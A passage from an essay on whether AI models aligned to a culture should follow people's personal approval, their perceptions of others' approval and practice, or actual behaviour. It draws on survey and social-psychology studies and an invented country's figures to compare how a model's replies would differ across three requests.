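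H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody counts twice in such a case. Each citizen has one vote, and ignoring the admirers would leave them with none. Hart seems right that nobody counts twice, but that doesn't settle whether the vote should cover other people's lives.

Many WVS items invite external preferences, because respondents judge divorce, abortion and homosexuality whether or not the matter affects them. The average then gives a stranger's view of a woman's divorce the same weight as her own. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow human aspirations instead of human flaws, points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms and that a legitimate process doesn't guarantee good ones. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how to align a model but not as the final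 standard, because they can be prejudiced or uninformed.

A defender of approval can answer that reporting an external preference is different from obeying it. The user in the invented country asked whether people there accept working wives, so she wanted to know other people's opinions. If she asks whether she should take the job, the assistant can mention those opinions and still leave the choice to her. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", which protects her in much the way Dworkin wanted.

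Dropping all external preferences would go too far. Most people's disapproval of bribery or cruelty concerns what others do, and a model that ignored it would have little morality left. The usual way to separate such cases from meddling is to ask whether the conduct harms anyone else. An approval survey doesn't show whether it does, since people who disapprove of working wives may sincerely believe that these women harm their children. The consensus rule in Collective Constitutional AI gives minorities some protection, but with only two groups, a small minority spread across both could still lose every vote. Following approval therefore requires some limit that doesn't itself come from counting who approves. Perceived approval would need such a limit too, because it consists of guesses about the same external preferences.

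### From a general opinion to a particular case

Suppose the user has a baby, the job is a night shift and her husband objects. The 80% who find it acceptable for married women to work may disagree about her case, and the figure doesn't show how they would split.

Written principles have the same weakness. OpenAI describes its Spec as "inherently underspecified" and notes that a single sentence about serving people across the range of opinion could lead to different rankings of the same replies. Askell and colleagues accept that rules often fail to anticipate situations, and mostly rely on Claude's judgement instead. That may produce better answers, but when the principles the public approved don't settle a case, the model uses judgement that the public hasn't been asked about.

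The obvious remedy is to ask about specific cases. A survey could describe a married woman's job and vary the hours, the age of her children, her husband's view, the kind of work and the family's need for money. Three versions of each circumstance would give 3⁵ = 243 possible cases. Researchers can show each respondent a few cases at random and estimate how much each circumstance changes approval. Sociologists call this design a factorial survey. The study of everyday norms used a simpler design, in which participants rated some of its 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

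Participants in OpenAI's exercise judged concrete replies, but the researchers still had to infer which general rule the rankings supported, and they concede that this is not an exact science. Participants also didn't have to weigh one principle against another, so someone might favour allowing erotica, for example, without having considered children's safety.

These are good reasons to ask more specific questions, but not to choose a different target. A survey that asks how many people out of 100 approve of working wives also leaves out details like the baby and the night shift.

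## The case for following what people believe others do and expect

The user in the invented country may have a job offer and want to know how people will react if she accepts it. 80% of them approve of wives working. But most of those who approve think they are in a minority, so they may not defend her, and some may join in criticizing her to avoid being criticized themselves. In that case, she could predict people's reactions better from the average guess of 45% than from the true figure of 80%.

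Those who want AI to follow what people believe others do and expect argue from cases like hers. They hold that an assistant fits a culture if it knows what members expect of one another, which may not be clear from their own opinions.

### Knowing the code

Chiu and colleagues' intersubjective approach to culture holds that people sometimes act on what they believe those around them value instead of on their own values. This behaviour gives others a reason to hold the same beliefs, so the beliefs can persist even after people's actual values have changed.

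People's picture of their society can also differ from their own opinions because the two arise in different ways. Chiu and colleagues suggest that people adopt values that are useful to them, while societies pass on values that help their members coordinate and are easy to communicate. In *Culture as Common Sense*, Zou, Tam and colleagues (2009) point to ordinary conversation as a cause. People talking to compatriots use familiar, traditional terms because they expect to be understood, so listeners think the speakers are more traditional than they are.

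On this account, a competent member of a culture need not agree with it. Both groups of researchers quote the anthropologist Roger Keesing, who in 1974 described cultural competence as a person's "theory of what his fellows know, believe, and mean". Immigrants can have such a theory without having grown up with the culture's values. Chiu and colleagues cite research showing that immigrants who know the host culture in detail adapt better and get on better with locals.

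A language model is in some ways like an immigrant. It has no family or upbringing in the country whose culture it is meant to follow, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to hold local values. But it can still learn what people there expect, for example that an Egyptian host expects a guest to leave a little food on the plate.

### Do perceptions explain behaviour?

Cross-cultural psychologists used to explain differences in behaviour mainly by personal values. But the differences they found between countries' values were often small and inconsistent. Zou and colleagues suspected that countries differed more in what people believed about their compatriots.

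In one of their four studies, 65 American and 64 Hong Kong Chinese students looked at a picture of a fish swimming in front of several others. The Americans gave an average rating of 3.66 out of 5 to the idea that something within the fish made it move, compared with 3.18 for the Hong Kong students. The students then rated how far they agreed that people's dispositions determine their behaviour, and how far their compatriots would agree. Both groups agreed to about the same extent, but the Americans expected their compatriots to agree more than the Hong Kong students expected theirs to.

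To find out how much of the difference these expectations explained, the researchers split the effect of country in two:

c = c′ + a × b

Here c is the total effect of country on the fish ratings, a is the effect of country on perceived agreement, and b is the effect of perceived agreement on the ratings when country is held fixed. With a = 0.27 and b = 0.20, the effect through perceived agreement was ab, or about 0.05 of the total 0.23, and c′ is the remaining 0.18. Perceived agreement accounted for a little over a fifth of the difference between countries. The two groups of students did not differ in their own beliefs, so those beliefs could not account for any of it.

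Another of the studies used data from 505 American and Polish students, who imagined that a soft-drink company had asked them to fill in a survey. Being told that all their peers had agreed swayed the Poles more, while being reminded that they themselves had always agreed before swayed the Americans more, though neither difference was quite statistically significant on its own. In both countries, students who saw their compatriots as more collectivist, meaning readier to put the group first, gave more weight to their peers' choices (correlations of 0.24 and 0.32). Students' own collectivism made no reliable difference (0.08 and 0.10).

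In the third study, 205 American and Chinese students completed sentences beginning "If only" about bad experiences. The Chinese students more often wished that something had not happened, as in "if only I had not gone to the party" (a mean of 43% of answers, compared with 27% for the Americans). The difference shrank but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for how much students thought their compatriots cared about avoiding mistakes.

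Comparisons like these can't rule out that some other difference between the countries explains the results. So Zou and colleagues also gave the fish task to 121 Hong Kong students who knew both cultures, and randomly varied whether the covering letter came from Hong Kong University or Boston University. Under the Boston letterhead, students who thought Americans believed strongly in dispositions were much more likely to explain the fish's movement by causes inside the fish. Under the Hong Kong letterhead, what they thought Americans believed made no difference. The corresponding effect for what students thought Chinese people believed was weaker. The letterhead did not change how strongly students' own beliefs were related to their explanations.

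Shteynberg, Gelfand and Kim (2009), in *Peering into the 'Magnum Mysterium' of Culture*, found something similar about blame. They asked 158 American and South Korean students to imagine that a colleague had delivered their project late and lost them a client. Half read that he had done it on purpose, and half that he had been in a car accident that was not his fault. Students who saw their compatriots as less collectivist blamed him more for the deliberate delay, and less for the accident, than other students did. Students' own collectivism had no such effect, and it was unrelated to the collectivism they perceived in their compatriots (a correlation of −0.02).

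| Study | What it measured | Own view | Perceived in compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, survey request | Collectivism | US 3.90, Poland 3.81 | US 3.16, Poland 3.56 |
| Zou and colleagues, fish | Belief that dispositions determine behaviour | US 5.54, Hong Kong 5.58 | US 6.46, Hong Kong 5.69 |
| Shteynberg and colleagues, blame | Collectivism | US 4.82, South Korea 4.60 | US 2.99, South Korea 3.76 |

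The own and perceived columns are often based on different questions, so the useful comparison is between countries within a column. In the blame study, the American students described themselves as more collectivist than the Korean students did, the reverse of what most psychologists would expect. Both groups' perceptions of their compatriots fit the usual view that Koreans are more collectivist.

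These results are a little weaker than they look. All the participants were students. In the Polish comparison, the scale for personal collectivism was also unreliable (0.55, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent items), which makes any effect of personal values harder to detect. In their published summary, Zou and colleagues conclude only that perceptions explain cultural differences "as much as" personal views do.

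A developer should also consider that the researchers measured perceptions of what others do and believe, rather than what others approve of. In the Polish comparison and the blame study, they asked how often compatriots behave in collectivist ways. In the fish study, they asked what compatriots believe about human behaviour.

Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2014) measured something closer to perceived approval. They described an independent person and an interdependent one to American and Japanese participants. Both groups said they would rather act like the independent person, but the Japanese, unlike the Americans, expected others to think better of the interdependent one. Iwata and Shimizu (2026) surveyed 144 people in China for *Preference-expectation reversal in China* and found that participants overestimated how highly others rated interdependent people and underestimated how highly others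 rated independent people.

If people conform because of the reactions they expect from others, they should conform less when nobody is watching. *Enriching Cultural Psychology With Research Insights on Norms and Intersubjective Representations* (Zou and Leung, 2015) describes an experiment in which Japanese participants favoured unusual products more in private than when others could see them choose. Chiu and colleagues describe another in which East Asians stopped playing down their own performance once the researchers paid them to estimate it accurately.

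People's perceptions of their compatriots sometimes match behaviour better than self-reports do. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) compared countries' conscientiousness using signs such as how fast postal workers served customers and how accurate public clocks were. People's ratings of their compatriots predicted these differences between countries, but their ratings of themselves did not, probably because they judged themselves against those around them. Zou and colleagues compare this to asking Americans and Japanese whether they are heavy. If everyone answers by local standards, the two averages will be similar, even though Americans weigh more.

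This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of self-reports between countries, including those from the WVS wherever respondents judge themselves by local standards. But people may have noticed that the clocks are right and the post office is quick, so it doesn't show that perceptions make clocks accurate.

Ronald Fischer (2006), as summarised by Chiu and colleagues, found that perceived values predicted conformity and traditional behaviour, while personal values predicted helpful, broad-minded and self-directed behaviour. So a person's perceptions of what others value may be a good guide to whether she attends a cousin's wedding, but a poor guide to whether she gives to a foreign charity. Gelfand and Harrington (2015), in *The Motivational Force of Descriptive Norms*, argue that perceived norms may guide people most when they face uncertainty or threat, want to make a good impression,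 or depend on others. Someone who asks an assistant how her neighbours will react is probably in at least one of these situations.

### Following a norm on condition

Perceptions would have this influence if people's preference for following a rule depends on what they think others do and expect, as in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. Suppose one husband in the invented country would object to his wife's job whatever anyone else did or thought. His objection is a personal conviction. Another husband would drop his objection if he learned that other wives work and nobody minds. He is following a social norm, and a survey of personal approval would not show why he objects.

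The end of foot-binding in China fits this account. Zou and colleagues recount that 99% of women in Dingzhou had bound feet in 1889, and thirty years later almost none did. Campaigners had persuaded progressive families to pledge publicly not to bind their daughters' feet, and more moderate families stopped when they saw their neighbours stop. Expectations could have changed that fast, but it is unlikely that private values did so everywhere.

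*Do the Right Thing: But Only If Others Do So* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) examines what people do when the two expectations behind a norm of this kind conflict. It uses the dictator game, in which one player divides some money with another who has no say. The researchers told some dictators what most people in an earlier session had done, and others what most had said dictators should do. Some received both messages, which conflicted. In these cases, dictators' choices followed what they expected other dictators to do. Once the researchers allowed for that expectation, beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect.

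This suggests that what people believe others do predicts their behaviour better than what they believe others approve of. A model that based its prediction only on the fact that everyone condemns tax evasion would overestimate how much tax people pay. But the dictators were strangers in a laboratory, where nobody could punish them for being selfish. The user's in-laws know who she is, so the disapproval she expects from them may matter more to her than expected disapproval did to the dictators.

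### Paying people to identify the norm

Survey respondents have little reason to think hard about what others believe. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) describes an experiment that rewards participants for predicting other people's answers. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then pick one action at random and give a bonus to everyone whose rating of it matches the group's most common one. Participants therefore do best by giving the rating they expect from others, even if their own opinion differs. Since everyone is trying to match everyone else, a shared understanding of what is appropriate gives them an answer to converge on.

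Krupka and Weber checked the ratings against behaviour in two versions of the dictator game. In one, the dictator starts with all $10. In the other, each player starts with $5 and the dictator can take the other player's share. Participants rated keeping everything as less appropriate when it meant taking the other player's money, and dictators in that version left the other player with more.

Suppose researchers ran the rating game in the invented country, with "appropriate" and "inappropriate" as the only ratings for a married woman taking a job. A man who approves, but thinks only 40% of people do, would expect "inappropriate" to win and choose it. If most participants reasoned this way, "inappropriate" would win, and they would collect their bonuses even though 80% of them approve. Paying people to guess the true share who approve, as in the game with the coin flip, would instead reward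 accurate guesses, because the researchers would check them against real opinions. Krupka and Weber's method therefore suits a developer who wants the code that people share, including its mistakes.

A bonus for matching other participants' answers would have made the ratings in the Global Study of Everyday Norms easier to interpret, because it would have given participants a reason to report the common view instead of their own.

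### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, apply a related idea directly to AI. Their definition of a norm has three parts:

- A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a compliment to a prison sentence.
- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done so before, such as decorating in red and green at Christmas.
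- A behaviour is normative if there is a convention across society, among strangers as well as friends, of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative.

Littering in a park breaks a norm, in this sense, because people conventionally disapprove of anyone who does it. The theory models a person as someone who completes patterns from memory, much as a language model continues a text. Such a person is sensitive to sanctions if

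p(act | memories that include someone's disapproval of it) < p(act | the same memories without the disapproval)

She learns the norm just as well from disapproval of someone else, even if that person never hears it. For example, she might hear her aunts complain about a cousin who went out to work.

Researchers can find norms of this kind by asking how people would treat someone. Leibo and colleagues describe research among the Turkana, herders in Kenya whose men go on cattle raids. The researchers told people stories about a warrior who had contributed nothing to a raid, and asked whether they would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or refuse to let him marry their daughter. People endorsed these sanctions more often if he had been a coward than if he had lacked skill. A survey could similarly ask what would happen to a married woman who took a job.

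The answers would not quite match any of the four measures. Sanctioning is actual behaviour, but it is directed at people who keep or break a rule. A woman's perception of what others approve of is based partly on the sanctions she has seen and heard about.

Leibo and colleagues think that developers put too much effort into finding values that everyone shares. In their view, societies contain deep disagreements and hold together because norms and institutions keep conflicts under control. An assistant should therefore learn what is appropriate in each setting. For example, a comedy-writing assistant can swear, but an assistant for kindergarten teachers should not. They propose that a company supply a general model with basic safeguards, and that communities and app developers adapt copies of it. A copy could keep learning from its community's approval and disapproval, including records of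 what moderators have banned people for. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) add that authority over such systems should be spread among several centres.

By this standard, the WVS is a crude target. It gives one average per country, seldom specifies a setting, and takes years to update. An assistant built on the theory would consider whether the user lives in a village or the capital, and who would learn about the job.

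However, people can easily mislead a model that learns from sanctions. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay coordinated to teach it offensive language. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a model should assess whether people are trustworthy before learning a norm from them, and that developers should test a newly learned norm before the model acts on it.

### What if people are wrong about each other?

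Perceptions of a whole nation may be little more than stereotypes. Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked people in 49 cultures to describe the typical member of their own, and the descriptions did not match the average personalities measured there. Chiu and colleagues reply that perceptions tend to match a country's institutions. For example, people in countries with individualist institutions see their compatriots as individualist. This suggests that the perceptions have some basis in reality, but institutions can be out of date as well. A law requiring a husband's permission for his wife to work may survive long after most people have stopped supporting it.

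I would put more weight on a different reply, which grants that people may be wrong about each other's opinions.

The mistake has real consequences if enough people act on it. Suppose the job is worth 10 points to the user, and she would lose 25 points if everyone she knows criticised her, and proportionately less if fewer did. If only the 20% who disapprove criticise her, she loses 0.20 × 25 = 5 points and should take the job. If half of the 80% who approve also criticise her because they think it is expected, her critics make up 20% + 40% = 60%. She then loses 15 points and is better off at home. Staying at home becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of the approvers criticise her.

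This reply depends on how many people enforce norms they privately reject. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) showed that some do. Participants tasted identical wines after hearing others praise one as better, and many said the same. Those who had conformed then gave a low rating to a dissenter who had found no difference, but mainly when the group could see their ratings. In the invented country, though, many approvers might keep quiet, and perceived approval would then exaggerate the risk to the user.

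Even where the risk is real, an assistant that told her "people here disapprove" would be saying something false and could reinforce the misperception. It could instead say that most people approve but believe others don't, so she may meet some criticism.

Sanctions can also support norms that nobody should follow. Leibo and colleagues concede this under the heading "pathological appropriateness", noting that people once considered slavery appropriate. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) is stricter and argues that developers should keep mere social pressure out of their targets. It counts something as a value only if it passes a further test, such as whether people accept it as a justification for acting. The invented country's rule against working wives might well fail, since most people there follow it only because they think others believe in it. The user would still have to live with the pressure,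 so an assistant needs to know about it even if it shouldn't endorse it.

It is also unclear whose perceptions a developer should collect. Zou and Leung point out that a nation is probably the most remote group people belong to, and that Republicans and Democrats in the United States have starkly different norms. Bou Malham and Saucier (2015), in *Intersubjective Norms*, recommend checking for agreement instead of assuming it. They look for a single pattern that accounts for much of what respondents say. If young people in the capital thought that 70% of their compatriots approved of working wives and older villagers thought that 20% did, the average of 45% would match neither group's view, and the user would need to know which group she was about to face.

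## The case for following what people actually do

In the invented country, 30% of married women work. Researchers didn't need people's opinions of working wives or guesses about their neighbours to get this number. Someone who wants AI models to follow actual behaviour would have the assistant start from that figure.

One reason is that conduct requires sacrifice, while answering a survey requires almost none. A man who tells an interviewer that it is fine for wives to work gives up nothing. If his own wife takes a job, he may have to cook dinner and explain himself to his mother. His willingness to do so is better evidence of what he values than a ticked box. What people give up also shows how strongly they feel. An approval survey counts a woman who is desperate to work and a woman who merely has no objection equally, but only the first would take a badly paid job an hour away.

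The other reason is practical. Suppose the user's job would start at seven in the morning. She needs to know whether nurseries open that early and whether local employers actually keep a job open for a woman who has a baby. She can't learn either from whether people approve of working wives.

### Inferring values from choices

Economists call the first idea revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 because nobody could directly measure the "utility" that consumers were supposed to maximise, whereas anyone could see what they bought. If a shopper buys goods *a* when she could have afforded goods *b*, she reveals that she prefers *a*:

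a is revealed preferred to b if she buys a and cost(a) ≥ cost(b) at the prices she faces

The theory also requires her choices to be consistent. If she later buys *b* when she could have afforded *a*, no fixed ranking that puts one above the other explains both purchases.

The same reasoning can measure how strong a preference is. If a woman turns down a job that would leave her 40 coins a day better off after bus fares and childcare, but accepts one that would leave her 60 better off, being at home is worth between 40 and 60 coins a day to her.

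Computer scientists have a related method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and a machine learns which actions earn them. The inverse method starts from the actions and infers the rewards that would explain them. It usually deals with sequences of actions, so a woman who sits through an unpaid training course can count as wanting the job the course leads to. Ho and Griffiths (2021) say in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that machines need to infer people's goals from their actions if they are to assist or cooperate with them.

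A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. For a wife choosing between work and home:

P(work) = exp(βu_work) / [exp(βu_work) + exp(βu_home)]

Here u is the value of each option to her, and β is how reliably she picks the better one. Rearranging gives

β(u_work − u_home) = ln[P(work) / P(home)]

With 30% of wives at work, the right-hand side is ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. If β is positive, this implies that wives in the invented country would on the whole rather stay at home. But the data determine only the product of β and the strength of the preference, so a strong preference that people follow carelessly looks the same as a weak one that they follow carefully. If people reliably chose what was worse for them, β would be negative and the conclusion would reverse. So the method needs an assumption about how rational people are before anyone can use it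 to infer what they want.

### When words and conduct differ

People don't always act on their stated attitudes, so a developer can't learn what they do just by asking about those attitudes. The classic evidence comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple from 1930 to 1932, when prejudice against Chinese people was common. They visited 67 hotels and other lodgings and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one place turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask whether each establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. Another 128 places that the couple had never visited gave almost the same answers.

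The study has serious flaws, and *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of university lecture slides, lists many of them. A waiter or desk clerk had dealt with the couple, but the owner may have answered the letter. LaPiere was usually with them, though 31 places served them in his absence. The couple were charming and well dressed and spoke English without a foreign accent, so they may not have matched what the owners pictured when they read the question. A question about whom a hotel will admit also concerns intentions or policy more than approval.

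Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers usually misread LaPiere as having shown that people don't act on their attitudes. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, and he objected that questionnaires don't measure it. On this view, the hotel staff showed their real attitude at the front desk, and an economist who believed in revealed preference would say roughly the same.

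The American hoteliers behaved better than their letters suggested, but other people behave worse than they say they will. Jerolmack and Khan's *Talk Is Cheap* (2014) describes a study by Pager and Quillian of employers' willingness to hire black men with criminal records. The employers' survey answers suggested that 61.7% would call such an applicant back, but only 14.7% did when such men applied. A developer therefore can't correct attitude surveys by a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error varies.

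Defenders of surveys reasonably reply that researchers often ask about the wrong thing. A 1969 review by Allan Wicker put the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour at about 0.15. But when Davidson and Jaccard (1979) followed married women for two years, the correlation between their attitudes and whether they used the contraceptive pill depended heavily on the question. It was 0.08 for attitudes to birth control in general, 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, and 0.57 for attitudes to using the pill in the next two years. In voting surveys, correlations reach 0.85. Specific questions therefore predict behaviour much better than vague ones, though asking a woman about her own use of the pill over the next two years is close to asking what she plans to do.

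### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Few studies observe the same act in many countries under the same conditions. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) did this with wallets in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Their assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries, handed an employee at the counter a wallet they said they had found in the street, and left. Each of the 17,303 wallets was a transparent case with a key, a shopping list and business cards giving the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

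Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. Country averages ranged from 14% to 76%. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also used wallets containing $94.15, and the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. In surveys in those three countries, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. This fits the idea that conduct reveals values when it is costly, since many employees passed up $94 that they could probably have kept.

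Surveys there also found that 89% of people considered it inappropriate to keep a lost wallet, well above any of the three reporting rates. Some of the difference may be due to laziness, since an employee can disapprove of keeping wallets and still never write the email.

*What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) tested which survey answers predicted the differences between countries. The table shows how many percentage points higher reporting rates were for each one-standard-deviation increase in a country's average answer.

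| Survey measure | What it measures | Rise in wallets reported |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger would return a small lost item | Perceived practice | 10.65 |
| Children should learn tolerance and respect | Personal approval | 10.2 |
| Most people can be trusted (mainly WVS) | Belief about others | 9.5 |
| False benefit claims, fare-dodging and bribe-taking are not justifiable (mainly WVS) | Personal approval | 6.4 |

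Three measures from a different survey, covering trust, generosity and returning favours, had no reliable relationship with wallet return rates. Survey questions that sound equally relevant can therefore be good or useless proxies for honest conduct, and a developer can't tell which without observing some conduct. The WVS "justifiable" questions, which AI researchers often use, fell between these extremes.

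The wallet results also contained information that the surveys lacked. The WVS trust question alone explained 43% of the variation in national income per head, and adding the wallet results raised this to 63%. That doesn't show that honesty makes countries rich. The employees all worked at front desks in large cities, but Tannenbaum and colleagues got similar results when they limited the WVS sample to employed people in cities of that size.

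### Actual behaviour is not perceived practice

Researchers use "descriptive norm" both for what people do and for what people believe others do. The wallet study shows how much the two can differ. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American results and promised a bonus for accuracy. On average, they expected employees to report 73% of empty wallets, 65% of those with $13.45 and 55% of those with $94.15. The actual reporting rates rose with the amount of money. Of 279 leading academic economists, 49% also predicted that the rates would fall, and only 29% predicted a rise.

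Yet the best predictor of a country's reporting rate was its people's belief about whether strangers return lost things. People can apparently tell whether their country is honest and still be wrong about the situations in which their compatriots are honest. They may judge hidden conduct less accurately, since earlier studies cited by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that perceptions of corruption matched observable corruption poorly.

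In the invented country, 30% of wives work but the average guess is 20%. Suppose the user will take the job only if at least a quarter of wives work, because she doesn't want to be one of a handful. An assistant that follows actual behaviour would tell her to take it, while one that follows perceived practice would tell her to turn it down. If she is worried about having nobody to share the school run with, the first is right, because that depends on how many other mothers work. If she is worried that her in-laws will find her peculiar, their guess matters more than the true figure. A council deciding how many nursery places to build should plan for the number of mothers who work, not the number people guess.

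### Does behaviour show what people value?

Critics of revealed preference often start by pointing out that people's choices are constrained. In the calculation above, the 30% employment rate among wives implied that they would rather be at home. But suppose that only 40 wives in every 100 have both a job offer and someone to look after the children, and that 30 of those 40 work. Among wives with a choice, 75% choose work, so the same behaviour now implies a preference for work, with ln(0.75/0.25) = +1.10.

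The best reply is that the principle holds but was applied to the wrong data. Revealed preference has always concerned choices among available options, and the other 60 wives didn't have the option. A researcher could look only at women with offers, or see what happens when a new nursery opens. This reply is sound where the information exists, but an employment register seldom includes who turned down a job.

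Habit and weakness of will are harder to deal with. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A New Explanation for the Attitude-Behavior Inconsistency Based on the Contextualized Attitude*, mention people who smoke although they think badly of smoking, and people who eat high-calorie food although they mean to lose weight. Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of rational choice is false, and describe an alternative called resource rationality, the idea that people do as well as they can with limited time and mental effort. A machine that allowed for these limits would be less likely to mistake a hurried choice for a considered one, but it would still need a way to recognise choices that people regret.

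A defender of behaviour might look for evidence of a smoker's values in other things she does, such as buying nicotine patches. But then someone has to decide whether the patches or the cigarettes reflect her values. Jerolmack and Khan describe the same problem in a rural Kansas community, where residents condemned alcohol in public and many drank moderately at home. The town also voted to stay officially dry. Drinking and voting are both behaviour, and counting them won't settle which one reveals what the residents value. The obvious next step is to ask them, which means relying again on what they personally approve of.

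People can also act against their own moral judgement without any weakness of will. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed Americans online about self-driving cars that must choose between killing a passenger and killing pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with someone else, such as a relative. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. These figures measure stated intentions rather than purchases, but if they are a fair guide to sales, a developer who inferred morality from sales would conclude that people think it more moral to protect passengers.

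People who buy a car that protects its passengers may still sincerely prefer that all cars minimise deaths, because a buyer chooses only her own car. Suppose that if every car protects its passengers, each person runs a yearly risk of 10 in a million of dying as a pedestrian in a crash that must kill either passengers or pedestrians. If every car minimises deaths, the risk is 2 in a million as a pedestrian and 3 as a passenger, or 5 in total. Any buyer can cut her own risk by 3 in a million by choosing a protective car, whatever everyone else drives. But if everyone does so, they each face a risk of 10 in a million instead of 5. A believer in revealed preference therefore can't infer from the purchases alone that the moral opinions are insincere.

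Bonnefon and colleagues found that people mostly didn't want a law enforcing the sacrifice, though one might expect them to in that case. Agreement with enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. So respondents' moral view had limits that the 76% doesn't show. These results don't show that respondents thought protecting passengers was right, and what people do can't by itself establish what they ought to do. An assistant could use such data to forecast which cars will sell without treating the forecast as moral advice.

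Records also over-represent whatever is easy to log. In the invented country, a tax register might show 18% of wives in work and miss the other 12%, who clean houses for cash or sew at home. A model trained on the register would learn about office jobs but little about this informal work. Even good records may not be comparable between countries. Economists have used voter turnout and blood donation as signs of public spirit, but Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that the rules on both differ between countries, so researchers mostly compare regions within one country.

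Asking people what they do covers behavior that isn't logged, but people exaggerate how often they vote and give to charity. In one study that Jerolmack and Khan cite, factory workers overstated how often they went to union meetings, perhaps because they were answering how often they ought to go. Observing people directly is better, as the wallet researchers did, but they needed 13 assistants and more than 17,000 wallets to study one kind of act.

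## The case for choosing the target by task

Perhaps developers should stop looking for a single best target, because a council planning nursery places and a woman worried about her in-laws need different facts about the same country. Language models describe societies, advise people and, increasingly, act for them by drafting documents or sorting job applications. On this view, a developer should work out what information a model needs for each kind of task, and accept that for some tasks no survey contains the answer.

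### Three requests

In the invented country, 80% of people approve of married women working and 30% of wives work, but people guess, on average, that 45% approve and 20% work. Suppose a model there receives two requests from the user who is thinking of taking a job, and a third from a personnel manager.

| Measure the model follows | "What do people here think of this?" | "How will my in-laws react if I take a job?" | "Draft our company's policy on hiring married women" |
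|---|---|---|---|
| Personal approval | Four in five people think it is fine. | They will probably be happy for you, as most people would. | The company welcomes applications from married women. |
| Perceived approval | Opinion leans slightly against it. | They may object, because people here expect wives to stay at home. | The company will hire married women only for posts where customers are unlikely to object. |
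| Perceived practice | It is rare. About one wife in five works. | They may find it odd, because they think few wives work. | The company will treat the hiring of a married woman as an exception. |
| Actual behaviour | About three wives in ten work. | They probably know some working wives, so it shouldn't shock them. | The company expects most married women to stay at home and will recruit mainly from other groups. |

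The first request is about opinions, so the user needs the reply based on personal approval. The one based on perceived approval is false, and the other two answer a question about employment that she didn't ask. A good reply would also mention that people underestimate each other's approval. Otherwise she may wonder why the country seems to disapprove of working wives when its people largely approve.

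The second request asks for a prediction about particular people. Perceived approval comes closest, but a model could do better by combining it with personal approval. Suppose that three-quarters of those who approve think they are in a minority. Out of every 100 people, 20 then disapprove, 60 approve but think most others don't, and 20 approve and think most others do. If these groups guess on average that 35%, 40% and 70% of people approve, the overall average is the familiar one:

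0.2 × 35 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 45%

If the user's mother-in-law is typical, she is three times as likely to approve but think others disapprove as she is to disapprove herself. Advice based only on personal approval would overlook her worry about the neighbours, and advice based only on perceived approval might wrongly treat her as an opponent. The most useful advice is probably to ask her in private what she thinks. The model should also ask the user what her in-laws are like, since the survey doesn't cover them.

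None of the four measures can settle the third request. The policy based on personal approval looks right only because the majority is tolerant. If 80% of people disapproved of working wives, the same model would draft a ban, which would be just as unfair to the women it shut out. The manager needs a policy that is lawful, treats applicants fairly and helps him find people who can do the job. Survey data can help him carry it out. Many wives wrongly expect disapproval, so his advertisements could say that married women are welcome, and employment figures could help him estimate how many of his staff will need childcare.

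### No survey says what a model should do

The trouble with the third request is an instance of an old problem. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality slip from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. A model that drafted the hiring policy from approval data would be relying on an argument like this:

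1. Most people approve of married women working.
2. A company should do what most people approve of.
3. So the company should hire married women.

A survey can support the first premise but not the second. The developer could ask people whether companies should follow majority opinion, but even if 90% said yes, she would still need a reason to follow the majority on that question. Someone eventually has to make a moral judgement that doesn't come from counting answers. The same problem arises with perceived approval and with both measures of behaviour.

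Surveys are still relevant. For the first request, the missing premise is only that a model should answer questions truthfully, which few people would dispute. Those who want AI to follow approval because people should have a say in it also rely on a moral premise, but they argue for it openly. The is-ought objection applies to developers who treat the survey result as the whole argument.

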